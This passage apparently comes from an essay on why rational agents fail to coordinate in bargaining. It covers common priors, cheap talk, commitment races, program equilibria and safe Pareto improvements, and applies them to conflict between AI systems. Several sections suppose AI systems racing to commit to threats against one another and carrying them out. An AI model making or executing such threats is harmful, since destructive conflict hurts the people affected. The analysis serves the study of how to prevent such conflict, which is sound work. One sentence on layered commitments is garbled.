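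Historians face a version of this problem. Levy warns that a state that overestimates its rival's hostility may arm itself and so provoke hostility that wasn't there before. Unless the analyst fixes the time at which to judge the state's perception, he says, this new hostility can look like proof that the perception was right. He also observes that decision-makers often have no final plan and act as the situation develops, in which case the misperception is to believe that they had one.

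Levy's warning about timing helps clarify the case of Ann and Bob. Once Bob has sealed the envelope, his demand is fixed and Ann can be wrong about it, so the case for calling her mistake a misperception is sound. Before that, while both are still deliberating and each is prepared to adjust to the other, there may be no demand of 60 for her to detect. At that stage, a player with excellent perception could still lack a reason to expect one split over another.

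Even if Bob's brain or code settles his demand in advance, that helps Ann only if she can read the demand without affecting it. If Bob is also reading Ann, his demand depends on what she does with her reading, and the two equations apply again.

### The common prior assumption

The common prior assumption says that people's beliefs differ only because their information differs. If that were true, rationality and shared information would determine what each player should expect. The buyer and the seller could not then have started with different priors, and one of them would have to have reasoned badly.

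A common prior is a single set of probabilities, shared by all the players, over every way the situation could turn out, including each player's choice and beliefs. Each player then receives some private information, rules out the possibilities that conflict with it, and scales up the remaining probabilities in proportion. Ann and Bob may end up with different beliefs, but anyone with Ann's information would believe what she does.

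In 1987, Robert Aumann used this assumption to prove that if the players have a common prior, and each is rational in every possibility on the list, then the probabilities of their choices form a correlated equilibrium. Their rationality is common knowledge because it holds in every listed possibility. In a correlated equilibrium, each player responds to a private signal, the signals may be related, and no player can gain by departing from what their signal suggests.

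Hédoin illustrates this with a version of Chicken in which two players, Ann and Bob, can each be soft or tough. If both are soft, they get 4 each. If only one is tough, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both are tough, they get nothing. A mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both soft, only Ann tough, or only Bob tough. The mediator then tells each player only whether they themselves are to be soft or tough.

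If Ann hears "soft", Bob is equally likely to be soft or tough. Either choice is then worth 2.5 to her on average, so she has no reason to disobey. If she hears "tough", she knows that Bob is soft, so being tough gets her 5 instead of 4. Bob is in the same position. Each player averages about 3.3, compared with 2.5 in the mixed equilibrium, and they never crash. The players don't need a mediator, because anything they privately notice and respond to can act as the signals.

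Aumann's theorem limits how often players can clash. In the 40/60 game, a rational Ann demands 60 only if she thinks Bob is at least twice as likely to demand 40 as 60. If the players share a prior, the outcome "Ann 60, Bob 40" must be at least twice as likely as a clash. By the same reasoning for Bob, "Ann 40, Bob 60" must also be at least twice as likely as a clash. Together, these two outcomes are at least four times as likely as a clash, so the chance of a clash can't exceed 1/5.

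The two confident players break this limit. Each is certain that the other will demand 40 and so assigns zero probability to a clash, yet they do clash. If they shared a prior that allowed for the clash, they couldn't both be certain that it wouldn't happen. If rational players must have a common prior, these two are not fully rational, and the defender who blames their clash on an error has a good case.

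However, a common prior doesn't make clashes rare in every game. Suppose the players may demand 1 or 99. Demanding 99 is worth the risk even if the other player has only a 1/99 chance of demanding 1. A common prior then allows a 98 percent chance of a clash and a 1 percent chance of each successful deal. Both players expect these odds, and neither can do better by changing only their own demand. The theorem also allows them to be certain of 60–40, to be certain of 40–60, or to toss a coin between the two, so it does not select an equilibrium.

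### Does rationality require a common prior?

Harsanyi thought so, and even proposed criteria, such as simplicity and treating like possibilities alike, for working out the right prior.

Aumann had shown in earlier work that if two people have a common prior, and their opinions about some event are common knowledge, those opinions must be identical. Related results imply that people with a common prior would not trade shares merely because they disagree about what the shares are worth, since each would learn something from the other's willingness to trade. Hédoin notes that people on real financial markets often make such trades. These people may be irrational, so their trades do not refute the assumption for rational agents, but the assumption still needs support from something other than how people behave.

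Stephen Morris examined the usual defences of the common prior assumption in 1995 and, on Hédoin's account, found most of them pragmatic. One defence is that without a common prior, economists could explain any behaviour by inventing suitable beliefs. That may be a good reason for economists to be careful, but it doesn't show that two people who disagree must be irrational. Hédoin adds that economists routinely let preferences differ from person to person, which gives them just as much freedom to invent explanations.

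Faruk Gul's 1998 objection concerns what a prior represents. On one interpretation, it describes what the players believed at a real earlier time, before they received their private information. But nothing guarantees that they agreed at that time or knew each other's beliefs, and it is odd for a player to have had probabilities for her own future choice. On the other interpretation, there was no earlier time, and the prior is just a way of writing down the players' current beliefs about the game, each other's beliefs and so on. Gul argued that Aumann's theorem has no obvious meaning on this interpretation, because it depends on the players agreeing about something that none of them ever believed.

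Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical, as idealised situations often are in mathematical arguments. He proved that if players with the same information always assign the same probabilities, and update them correctly, then they have a common prior. Hédoin considers this circular, since the first condition is more or less the common prior assumption. Aumann also saw no evidence that people could knowingly hold different priors. Hédoin offers sports betting as a counterexample, since people with the same information often disagree there.

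The critics have the stronger argument when it comes to the players' own choices. Harsanyi's view is plausible for a lottery with known rules, where someone who gives the wrong odds has usually made an identifiable mistake. We can't identify such a mistake when Ann gives 75 percent and Bob's other acquaintances give 55. Bob's choice would settle the matter, but it depends on his own prior about Ann.

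Hédoin suggests that people may get common priors from belonging to the same community, and quotes the economist Herbert Gintis, who held that common priors "are the product of common culture". If so, common priors don't come from rationality, and two rational strangers, like Schelling's native and tourist in New York, may lack them.

### The prior selection problem

Stefan Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (Center on Long-Term Risk) raises the same difficulty for independently developed AI systems. The standard solution for games with private information requires the players to know each other's priors about that information. But many priors are reasonable, and rationality alone does not determine which one each player should use. Torges calls this the prior selection problem.

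A mistaken expectation about the other player's choice could cause harm when one system threatens another. Suppose the target doesn't know whether the threat is real. Giving in would cost it 30 and suffering the threat would cost it 100, so it should give in only if it puts the chance that the threat is real above 30 percent. The threatener assumes that any sensible target would put the chance at 50 percent. It expects the target to give in, so it binds itself to carry out the threat if the target refuses. But the target puts the chance at 20 percent and refuses, so the threatener carries out the threat, although it would have preferred not to.

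If both had used 50 percent, the target would have given in, and if both had used 20 percent, the threatener would have foreseen the refusal and made no threat. Sharing either prior would have prevented the conflict. But the threatener does better if they share the higher figure and the target does better with the lower one, so two systems that tried to agree on a prior would have something new to bargain over.

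In the Center's account, a machine-learning system's priors could depend on the random numbers that set its initial state, or on which other agents it happened to meet in training. More experience would not necessarily lead two systems to agree, because several models of another agent can fit everything it has done so far and still give different predictions for a situation it has never faced, such as a serious threat.

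A footnote in the same article calls the effects of mismatched priors "misperception", but they don't fit Acemoglu and Wolitzky's definition because neither system has misobserved an action.

### What better information can fix

Part of this disagreement is about what "misperception" means. Someone who calls every false belief a misperception will count Ann's expectation of 40 as one, while someone who requires a faulty observation won't. They can still agree on everything that happened and how to prevent it next time.

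They may also disagree substantively about what would have prevented the clash. When private information causes a war, the missing fact is about one of the parties. Clifton explains that peaceful equilibria become possible if both sides learn exactly how willing the other is to fight. Accurate information doesn't always make peace more likely, though. Jervis thinks that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have gone to war much sooner.

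Better information can make peace an equilibrium without ensuring that the players select it. In a model that Acemoglu and Wolitzky use, two states each choose between peace and attack, and each thinks the other may be an aggressive type that always attacks. For illustration, let mutual peace be worth 1 to each, mutual attack 0, attacking a peaceful state 0.5, and being attacked while peaceful −1. Suppose each state puts the chance of facing the aggressive type at 40 percent. Even if a non-aggressive opponent would choose peace, peace is worth only 0.2 and attacking is worth 0.3, so two non-aggressive states attack each other. If it then becomes common knowledge that neither is aggressive, the game becomes a Stag Hunt. Mutual peace is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual attack, because a state that expects an attack still does better to attack.

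More shared evidence can keep players with different priors from clashing, but it doesn't always lead them to an efficient split. Suppose Ann and Bob read a record of 1,000 bargains instead of 10, with the same 60 percent of players demanding 40. Their priors now carry little weight, and each puts the chance that the other will demand 40 at about 60 percent. This is below two-thirds, so both demand 40 and leave 20 unclaimed, even though their beliefs about each other's group match the record. More accurate odds wouldn't help in the mixed equilibrium either, but a public coin toss to decide who gets 60 would raise the total from 80 to 100.

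The confident players also need a shared rule, such as "divide equally" or "the seller gets 60". Once both players know the rule, it is also information, as a defender of the misperception view can point out, because it tells Ann what Bob will demand. Until then, Ann can't discover which rule Bob follows by examining the game more closely, and if Bob is waiting to find out which rule she follows, there is not yet a rule for either of them to discover.

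## Would communication, transparency or commitment power solve the problem?

If Ann and Bob can't work out which rule the other follows, they can prevent some clashes by asking, by binding themselves to a demand in advance, or by letting each other inspect their reasoning. More capable agents would probably be better at all three. But Ann and Bob still prefer different equilibria, and each can use these abilities to push for the one they prefer.

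### Talking first

Talk can help players coordinate even when it is "cheap", which game theorists define as free, non-binding and unverifiable. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together at any of three equally good restaurants. Susan names one. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, which gives her a reason to go there too. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing. It is also self-signalling, meaning that she wants him to believe it only if it is true. There is always a "babbling" equilibrium in which talk means nothing and listeners ignore it, but Farrell and Rabin think people who share a language would not behave that way.

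In 1990, Robert Aumann questioned whether communication would help in the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 9, 8 and 7. If Ann tells Bob she will hunt stag and he believes her, she does best to keep her word. But even if she plans to hunt hare, she wants him to believe her, because she gets 8 if he hunts stag and only 7 if he hunts hare. Aumann concluded that Bob learns nothing from her message. Farrell and Rabin find the argument forceful, but suspect that talk would do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate.

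Coordinating through talk is harder when the players want different outcomes. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. Rasmusen (2001) points out in *Notes on Item 30* that Farrell assumed a firm that stays out is better off if its rival enters than if neither does. This makes the game resemble Battle of the Sexes, where each player would rather go along with the other's choice than end up apart.

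Suppose Ann and Bob each get 2 from meeting at their own favourite event, 1 from meeting at the other's favourite, and 0 from missing each other. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. They meet with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, and each expects a payoff of 2/3. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, argues that if the players can't distinguish their roles, the mixed equilibrium is the only one that could describe their behaviour.

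Now let them announce a destination at the same time before they set out. Ellingsen and Östling (2009), in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, set out Farrell's two main assumptions. If the announcements match, both players go where they said. If not, they return to the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 2/3 to each. Let q be the probability that Bob announces his favourite, the fight. Ann's payoffs are then:

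| | Bob announces the fight (q) | Bob announces the ballet (1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann announces the ballet** | 2/3 | 2 |
| **Ann announces the fight** | 1 | 2/3 |

In a mixed equilibrium, both announcements must be worth the same to her:

2q/3 + 2(1 − q) = q + 2(1 − q)/3.

The solution is q = 4/5, and the same holds for Ann, so each announces their favourite 80 percent of the time. Their announcements match with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent. In the other 68 percent of cases they meet 4/9 of the time, which adds about 30 percentage points. The chance of meeting rises from 44 to about 62 percent, and each player's expected payoff rises from 0.67 to 0.93.

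Even so, Bob would do better if they both went to the ballet, which would give him 1. He can't guarantee that by announcing the ballet, because Ann announces the fight one time in five, and then their announcements don't match, since each has named the other's favourite.

### Why more talk doesn't finish the job

With a second round of announcements, a disagreement in the first round does less harm, so both players become more stubborn. The table extends this calculation to further rounds, treating each round as the fallback for the one before it.

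| Rounds of talk | Chance that a player first announces their favourite | Chance of meeting | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.4% | 0.667 |
| One | 80% | 62.2% | 0.933 |
| Two | 94.1% | 66.4% | 0.996 |
| No limit | Approaches 100% | Approaches 66.7% | Approaches 1 |

Farrell found that players can't coordinate completely by talking in this kind of equilibrium if their interests conflict even slightly. As the number of rounds of talk grows, each player's expected payoff approaches the payoff from meeting at the other's favourite event. If meeting at their own favourite is worth 1.1 to each player and meeting at the other's is worth 1, the chance of meeting approaches about 95 percent. If the two are worth 99 and 1, it approaches 2 percent, barely above the 1.98 percent chance without talking.

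Matthew Rabin proved in 1994 that, in any game with enough rounds of talk, every plausible equilibrium gives each player at least what they would get in the other's favourite equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin explain that this is because a player can always give up and tell the other to choose. In the table, unlimited talk gives Ann and Bob no more than this minimum.

The 62 percent figure assumes that the players use the same random strategy and fall back on the mixed equilibrium when they disagree, so it is not a forecast of how often real couples would meet. If both understood that only Ann may speak, she would name the ballet, Bob would follow and they would always meet. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) tested both arrangements with people in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* and found that one-way messages worked best. But Ann and Bob would each like to be the speaker.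 Crawford expects people with a full natural language to do much better than these models predict.

But Farrell's assumptions already give the players some coordination. Ellingsen and Östling point out that rationality alone does not put silent players in equilibrium. Talking doesn't either, unless one assumes that the players are already in equilibrium when they talk. A later analysis, *Let's talk it over*, concludes that matching announcements in models like Farrell's are not a full meeting of minds.

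Heller and Kuzmics (2020), in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, propose a test for equilibria when players' preferences are private. An equilibrium passes if, after the players have talked, another chance to talk would not let them move together to one that is better for both. Ann and Bob's fallback fails, because both would rather meet anywhere than accept its expected payoff of 2/3. Sophisticated players might therefore never accept the fallback, but Ann and Bob already know they would both be better off meeting, and they have spent every round disagreeing about where.

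### Tossing a coin

A public coin toss could end the argument. If heads means the ballet and tails means the fight, Ann and Bob always meet, and each expects a payoff of 1.5. The loser of the toss has no reason to back out, because going to the other event alone is worth nothing. In Powell's territorial dispute, by contrast, the loser of a lottery might still gain by fighting.

The players can randomize without a coin. Farrell and Rabin suggest that each could say "odd" or "even" at the same moment. They would go to one event if the words matched and to the other if they differed. If Bob picks his word at random, Ann's choice can't change the odds, and vice versa.

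For this to work, the players must already agree that the toss will decide, that the first toss counts, and what each result means. They must also agree on the odds. A device that picks the ballet 70 percent of the time gives Ann 1.7 and Bob 1.3. Both would prefer this to the 0.93 they get from one round of talk, and the same is true at any odds, because each player always gets at least 1. Instead of choosing between two places to meet, Ann and Bob must now choose from a continuous range of lotteries, which they rank in opposite order, just as they did with splits of the pie.

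A fair coin stands out because no other odds treat identical players identically. If both players accept this as decisive, they have solved the problem. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people would usually do so, and think each would more likely argue for their own favourite. They contrast informal talk with mechanism design, the study of how to write the rules of an interaction, where a designer could make the fair lottery one of the rules.

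### Moving first

Commitment can also solve the problem. If Ann buys a ballet ticket and shows it to Bob, his best reply is to join her. Hammond (2007) argues in *Beyond Normal Form Invariance* that moving first can help even if the second player doesn't see the move. Bob can work out what Ann would have told him if she could have spoken, and act on that.

In the demand game, a player who visibly commits to demanding 99 leaves the other with a choice between 1 and nothing. The outcome is efficient, but both players have a strong reason to commit first. If they commit at the same moment, they are playing the original game again.

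In 1982, Crawford developed a theory of how such attempts lead to disagreement. In his model, each player can revoke a commitment at a cost that only that player knows. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, summarises the result as showing that disagreement can occur, and that every equilibrium carries some risk of it if high revoking costs are unlikely.

A simplified example shows why. Ann and Bob can each stay open to any deal or declare that they will accept nothing below 80. A declaration has a 50 percent chance of sticking, and otherwise the player can drop it for free. Assume that both then learn which declarations stuck. If neither did, they split the pie equally. If only one did, that player gets 80 and the other 20. If both did, they get nothing. Ann's expected payoffs are:

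| | Bob stays open | Bob declares |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann stays open** | 50 | 35 |
| **Ann declares** | 65 | 37.5 |

Declaring is better for Ann whatever Bob does, and likewise for Bob, so both declare. A quarter of the time, both declarations become binding and they lose the pie. Each expects 37.5, although each could have had 50 if neither had declared. Neither has mispredicted the other's strategy. A further danger in Crawford's version is that a player who could back down with little loss may hold out in the hope that the other will back down first.

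Now suppose that declarations are binding 90 percent of the time. If Bob declares, Ann gets 23 by staying open and only 9.5 by declaring, so she should stay open. If he stays open, she should declare. The game is now a form of Chicken. It has efficient equilibria in which exactly one player declares, but the players disagree about who that should be.

Stronger commitment can also increase losses before it reduces them. In the example, if declarations stuck only 10 percent of the time, both players would still make them, but they would lose the pie only 1 percent of the time. If declarations stuck 50 percent of the time, they would lose it 25 percent of the time. Clifton similarly warns that making AI systems' commitments somewhat more credible could encourage them to threaten one another more often and increase the total losses from conflict.

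### Commitment races

A driver in Chicken can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, since the other driver then has to swerve. Both drivers therefore want to commit as soon as possible. Clifton calls this problem "commitment races" in his research agenda, a term he takes from the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might likewise rush to commit to carrying out threats if others don't meet their demands.

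The sooner an agent commits, the less it can know about what the other has already committed to. With the Chicken payoffs from earlier, Ann and Bob will each commit to daring if more than 90 percent sure that the other is still free to swerve. If both are wrong, they will have made incompatible commitments that neither can undo.

Better technology for keeping promises doesn't remove the risk that agents will make incompatible commitments. A perfectly credible commitment takes away the last chance to swerve. Clifton argues that the problem remains however well agents can prove what they have committed to, because they sometimes have to commit before they know what others will do.

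A cautious agent could accept any efficient deal instead of racing. Torges, in his article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, objects that others could easily exploit such an agent. If Bob knows that Ann will accept anything, he will offer her 1. To avoid this, she might commit to rejecting unfair offers, but then she needs a standard of fairness that Bob's commitments also satisfy.

Clifton considers a more careful kind of commitment, in which Ann commits to crashing only if Bob refuses a particular split of the prize, rather than threatening to crash unless she gets all of it. The split should give each player more than they expect from the mixed equilibrium of the original game. With Clifton's Chicken payoffs, that equilibrium is worth −0.1 to each player, so every possible split qualifies. Ann and Bob might choose one by using the same bargaining solution, but Clifton calls the scheme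 brittle because it fails if they use different solutions or have slightly different estimates of each other's payoffs.

### Programs that read each other

Transparency has mixed effects on commitment races. A country that monitors its rival closely can probably detect a doomsday device before it is finished, and so avoid making a conflicting commitment. But transparency also makes commitments more useful to those who make them. As Clifton notes, a driver in a game of Chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if nobody can see it happen.

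In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced a model of complete transparency. Each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then acts. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

This can make cooperation possible in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. With Clifton's payoffs, each player gets −1 if both keep quiet and −2 if both inform. If only one informs, the informer gets 0 and the other gets −3. Tennenholtz's program keeps quiet if the other program is an exact copy of it, and informs otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets −1. If Bob submits anything else, Ann's program informs on him, and he gets −2 at best. The same is true for Ann, so neither player has a reason to switch programs.

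The players must still choose the same program. Even an extra space in Bob's copy would make both programs inform. In the demand game, the choice also determines who gets more. Suppose Ann is the seller, Bob is the buyer, and both submit this program:

*If the two programs are identical, demand 60 for the seller and 40 for the buyer. Otherwise demand 100.*

This is a program equilibrium, because a player who submits anything else gets nothing. The same is true if the programs specify 50–50, or any other split that gives both players something. If Ann submits the 60–40 version and Bob submits the 50–50 version, each program reads the other perfectly, finds a difference and demands 100. Ann and Bob clash because they had to choose their programs before either could read the other's.

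Ann could submit a more flexible program that finds out what Bob's program will demand and takes the rest, but then Bob can submit a program that always demands 99. If both submit flexible programs, each program waits for the other's output, and the players face the same difficulty as the two perfect predictors. Letting the players inspect each other's programs and then revise their own would not solve the problem either, because the first player to make a program final would have the advantage.

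### More good equilibria to choose from

Kalai and colleagues showed that conditional commitments and a shared random draw can make any efficient outcome an equilibrium if it gives each player more than they could guarantee alone. Clifton's classification of conflicts relied on this result.

Commitments can help the prisoners, but they also create a new source of disagreement. Without commitments, the game has one equilibrium, in which both inform and each gets −2. With commitments, the prisoners can agree that both will keep quiet. They can also agree to use a shared random draw that gives Ann a 25 percent chance to inform while Bob keeps quiet, and otherwise has both keep quiet. Ann then expects −0.75 and Bob −1.5, which is better for both than −2. But Ann may commit only to this arrangement, while Bob commits only to the same arrangement with their roles reversed. Both then inform, as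 they would have without commitments.

The same thing happens in Battle of the Sexes. The players could already meet at either event without commitments, and conditional commitments also let them enforce any lottery between the two. Each player can guarantee only 2/3 alone, and every such lottery gives each player at least 1, so all of them are possible equilibria. With the commitments Kalai and colleagues describe, players can hold each other to a chosen outcome, but they still have to choose one.

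It also assumes that the players can verify each other's commitments. Clifton gives the example of two robots that play by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's code, but neither can be sure that the code controls which button the other presses. In his article on conflict between AGIs, Clifton adds that advanced systems might be too complex to verify. Building more transparent versions of themselves might also take them so long that they would fall behind a rival.

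### Merging into one agent

Two AI systems could avoid future clashes with each other by negotiating a treaty and building a single successor whose goal is to carry it out, which Clifton calls a "value handshake". Because the successor acts for both, the two systems can no longer misjudge each other, and neither has to trust the other to keep its word.

Suppose Ann and Bob expect to face a hundred disputes, each over a pie of 100. If they bargain separately, they risk a clash in every one. If they build a joint successor, they need to agree only once, on how much weight to give each of their interests. That is a large improvement, but the weights divide a combined pie of 10,000, so each has more to gain by holding out. If Ann will build only a successor that gives her interests 60 percent of the weight and Bob insists on equal weights, they won't build one.

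Torges considers a similar choice for AI developers, who could build a single joint system or separate systems with compatible ways of bargaining. He prefers the joint system because it would remove the need for bargaining between systems and make it harder for either developer to back out. But the developers would have to agree on how to trade off their goals or divide ownership. They would also need an organisation to run the project, whereas an agreement on compatible features would largely enforce itself. Torges knew of no real case in which parties had merged just to solve a coordination problem.

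Clifton points out that AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can design successors or inspect one another. In that case, they would face the most dangerous disputes with little more ability to make commitments than people have.

### A superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev

Torges, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses the Cuban Missile Crisis to argue that no amount of bargaining skill guarantees success. Both governments regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe and would probably have preferred complete surrender, but they still came close to war. Torges thinks that a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could also have failed, because the ability to settle on the same equilibrium is largely separate from intelligence or bargaining skill.

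The two leaders would need a shared rule for choosing a settlement, and they would have to bargain over it, just as Ann and Bob bargained over Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. They could look for a procedure to choose the rule, but each procedure would also favour one of them. Torges describes this as "incompatibility problems all the way down".

The example illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it. The real leaders did not have complete information, since they were unsure about each other's intentions, and the crisis ended without war. Torges claims only that success is not guaranteed. The series of possible disputes is endless, but the parties will not necessarily have all of them. If Kennedy and Khrushchev happen to expect the same rule at any level, they can stop there. Torges's regress is a problem for the view that intelligence alone must lead them to that shared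 expectation.

Clifton suggests that agents could make layered commitments, under which incompatible demands at one level send them to a different bargaining process at the next. He also mentions safe Pareto improvements, which aim to make a clash less harmful. Each new level gives the players another chance to agree, but they concede less when they know there is another level to fall back on. This is why the chance of agreement in Farrell's model never exceeds two-thirds, however many rounds of talk the players have. If each round offered an independent 32 percent chance of agreement, the chance when there is only one round, ten rounds would leave only a 2 percent chance of failure.

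### Can anything stop the regress?

A fair coin can stop it when the players are in identical positions and both consider equal treatment decisive. When their positions differ, it is less clear which lottery would be fair. In the earlier bargaining problem, Nash's rule gave Ann and Bob 50 each, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gave Ann 66.7 and Bob 33.3. Tossing a coin between the rules would give them 58.3 and 41.7 on average. But suppose Ann proposes a third rule that gives her 90 and Bob 10, and asks for a lottery in which all three rules are equally likely. She would then expect 68.9, more than either original rule gives her. The players must therefore agree on which rules are reasonable enough to include before they can draw lots.

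If neither player knows whom a rule will favour, neither has a reason to fight over it, so ignorance can help even when a lottery can't. Suppose there are two rules, A and B. Each gives one player 66.7 and the other 33.3, and both get nothing if they don't agree on a rule. If Ann and Bob both think that each rule is equally likely to favour either of them, each rule is worth 50 to both. Like Susan and Roberto choosing a restaurant, they only need one of them to name a rule.

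Even partial ignorance about whom each rule favours can help players coordinate. Suppose Ann is 60 percent sure that rule A will favour her, and Bob is 60 percent sure that rule B will favour him. Rule A is then worth 53.3 to Ann and rule B 46.7, with the values reversed for Bob. In Farrell's model, unlimited talk would lead them to the same rule about 93 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent if they knew for certain whom each rule favoured.

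Torges sees this as a reason for AI developers to reach an agreement early instead of leaving the problem to the systems they build. Today's developers can hardly tell which bargaining rule would benefit them decades from now, but they know they want to avoid a catastrophe. Successor systems that could foresee each rule's consequences would have more to argue about. Torges also cites Young, who observed that negotiators who know the full range of efficient deals tend to start manoeuvring at once for the one that is best for them. Those who don't know the range have to explore it together. They may miss some gains, but they are less likely to end in a stalemate.

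More capable agents could do worse here. They could imitate ignorance by adopting the rule they would have accepted before they knew whom it favoured. But an agent that knows it would do better under another rule gives something up by doing this, and needs to expect its counterpart to do the same. The two would also have to agree on how much knowledge to disregard. Ann might be willing to disregard which player she is but not that she has more options than Bob, and in the earlier bargaining problem they disagree about whether those extra options should matter.

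Torges raises the most hopeful possibility, which is that the agents discuss the axioms and agree on a rule. This goes beyond the announcements in Farrell's model, where the value of each outcome to Ann and Bob is fixed, so they can only try to influence each other's expectations. If they discuss the axioms, Bob might come to see that Ann's larger range of options matters to fairness, and accept less because of it.

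Bob would have to care about fairness for its own sake, though, or at least prefer a rule he could defend. A purely self-interested Bob could follow every step of Ann's argument and still insist on the axioms that give him 50. Torges doubts that AI development will reliably produce systems willing to reason this way, and development might also fix their bargaining preferences before they can discuss them.

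Deliberation also takes time, which is a disadvantage in a commitment race. If Bob irrevocably commits to demanding 60 while Ann is still comparing axioms, her best reply is to demand 40, even if she later proves that an equal split is fair.

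## What can players do to limit losses when their demands are incompatible?

Ann and Bob may never agree on a rule for choosing an equilibrium, but they can still lose less when they disagree. Ann can accept some demands that she considers unfair, but not so often that Bob gains by making them. They can also keep their demands and change what happens after those demands clash.

### Accepting unfair demands some of the time

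Suppose Ann thinks an equal split is fair, Bob demands 60, and she can see his demand before she answers. Always accepting such demands would invite exploitation, but always refusing them would leave both players with nothing, even when Bob sincerely believes that 60 is fair.

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a compromise. A player can accept an unfair bargain as long as the other player also ends up with less than a fair bargain would give them. Ann can do this by refusing some of the time. If she accepts a demand for 60 with probability 5/6, Bob expects 5/6 × 60 = 50, the same as from a fair demand. If she accepts slightly less often, he loses by demanding 60. In general, she should accept an unfair demand of d with a probability just under 50/d.

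| Bob's demand | Ann's chance of accepting (just under) | Bob's expected payoff (just under) | Ann's expected payoff (just under) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83.3% | 50 | 33.3 |
| 75 | 66.7% | 50 | 16.7 |
| 90 | 55.6% | 50 | 5.6 |

When Bob demands 60, Ann expects about 33 under this policy, compared with 40 if she always accepted. Bob expects almost as much as he would have got from a fair split, so Ann bears nearly all of the loss. But if Bob is sincere and won't lower his demand, 33 is still much better for her than the nothing she would get by always refusing.

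Yudkowsky's own example uses payoffs instead of probabilities. Two players who can read each other's code play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. A player who considers 12–12 fair should refuse 9–14 (9 for her, 14 for the other player), and also 11–13, even if the other player sincerely thinks 11–13 is fair. But she can accept 10–11, because the other player then also gets less than 12. Each player prepares a series of such concessions, and they look for one that both can accept.

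A commenter named Stuart proposed a less wasteful version, in which each player gets the share that the other considers fair. If Ann thinks a 50–50 split is fair and Bob thinks 40–60 is, she gets 40, he gets 50, and they waste only 10. Bob can't gain by exaggerating his claim, since it affects only Ann's share. But he doesn't lose by it either, so he could cut her share on a whim or threaten to do so. Yudkowsky's version avoids this because each step away from fairness reduces both players' payoffs.

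The policy depends on Ann following through. Once Bob has demanded 60, accepting would get her 40 and refusing would get her nothing, so she needs a binding commitment, a reputation to protect or code that Bob can read. As Yudkowsky points out, she must also consider Bob's alternatives. If Bob could get 20 elsewhere after a refusal, he would average 53.3 if Ann accepted 5/6 of the time. To deter him, she would have to accept less than 3/4 of the time, and she would then expect less than 30.

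The policy also does not determine what is fair. If Ann sincerely believes that she deserves 60, she will turn down a demand for 50 more than a fifth of the time, and each player will get slightly less than 40 on average.

### Replacing the clash

Ann can't use graded rejection in the original demand game because she has to choose before she sees Bob's demand. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) develops an approach that works even when both players choose at the same time. For example, suppose the players may demand 40 or 60, and a clash now leads to a lawsuit that costs each of them 20 on top of the lost pie.

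| | Bob: 40 | Bob: 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| **Ann: 60** | 60, 40 | −20, −20 |

Ann and Bob send representatives to bargain for them. They tell the representatives to bargain as if a clash still cost each side 20, but they agree that if both representatives demand 60, Ann and Bob will skip the lawsuit and get 0 each. If the representatives make the same demands as before, a clash costs each player 20 less and nothing else changes. Ann and Bob don't have to predict how likely a clash is, or which equilibrium their representatives expect, to see that the agreement helps them.

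In the formal definition, Π(G) is the outcome that the representatives would reach in a game G. Ann and Bob may have no idea what it is. The function u gives the two players' true payoffs. A modified game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G))

for every player, with certainty. It is a strict improvement if there is also some chance that at least one player does better. An ordinary improvement might raise both players' payoffs on average while leaving one of them worse off in some cases, which this definition rules out.

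In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries each want to annex a desert that contains oil. Each can send its army or just its leader, and can either demand the desert or hold back. A country with an army can invade one without, so by default both send armies, and if both also demand the desert, they go to war. In the safe Pareto improvement, both countries leave their armies at home and tell their negotiators to treat a clash between leaders as a war. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives the same one, because otherwise one could send its army against an undefended rival.

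The argument assumes two things about the representatives. First, they never play a strictly dominated strategy, and removing one from the game does not change how they play. Second, if two games without dominated strategies have the same structure, the representatives play them the same way, whatever the strategies are called. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each representative looks up every game in a book that lists one action for each possible structure. The representatives may have different books, so they may still make incompatible demands.

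The second assumption is open to doubt. In Schelling's game of heads or tails, people had only the labels to go on. A negotiator who would hesitate to send an army might demand the desert more readily when only a leader has to go. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest treating any context that matters as part of the game's description, but their result then applies only if the new game preserves that context.

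A safe Pareto improvement also can't change an outcome that is already efficient. In another of their examples, the representatives may reach 4–0 or 0–4 with equal probability, although 3–3 is available. Always choosing 3–3 would be better for both players on average, but whoever would have received 4 would get 1 less.

### Do cheaper clashes invite higher demands?

Ann's representative acts as if a clash costs 20, although it no longer does. If Ann bargains for herself, she knows the true cost and may change her demand. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Bob will demand 60. When a clash costs 20, demanding 60 is worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 20 = 36, which is less than 40, so she asks for 40. When a clash costs nothing, demanding 60 is worth 42, so she asks for 60. If Bob reasons in the same way, they both demand 60 and lose the pie. Under the threat of a lawsuit, each would have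 asked for 40 and received it.

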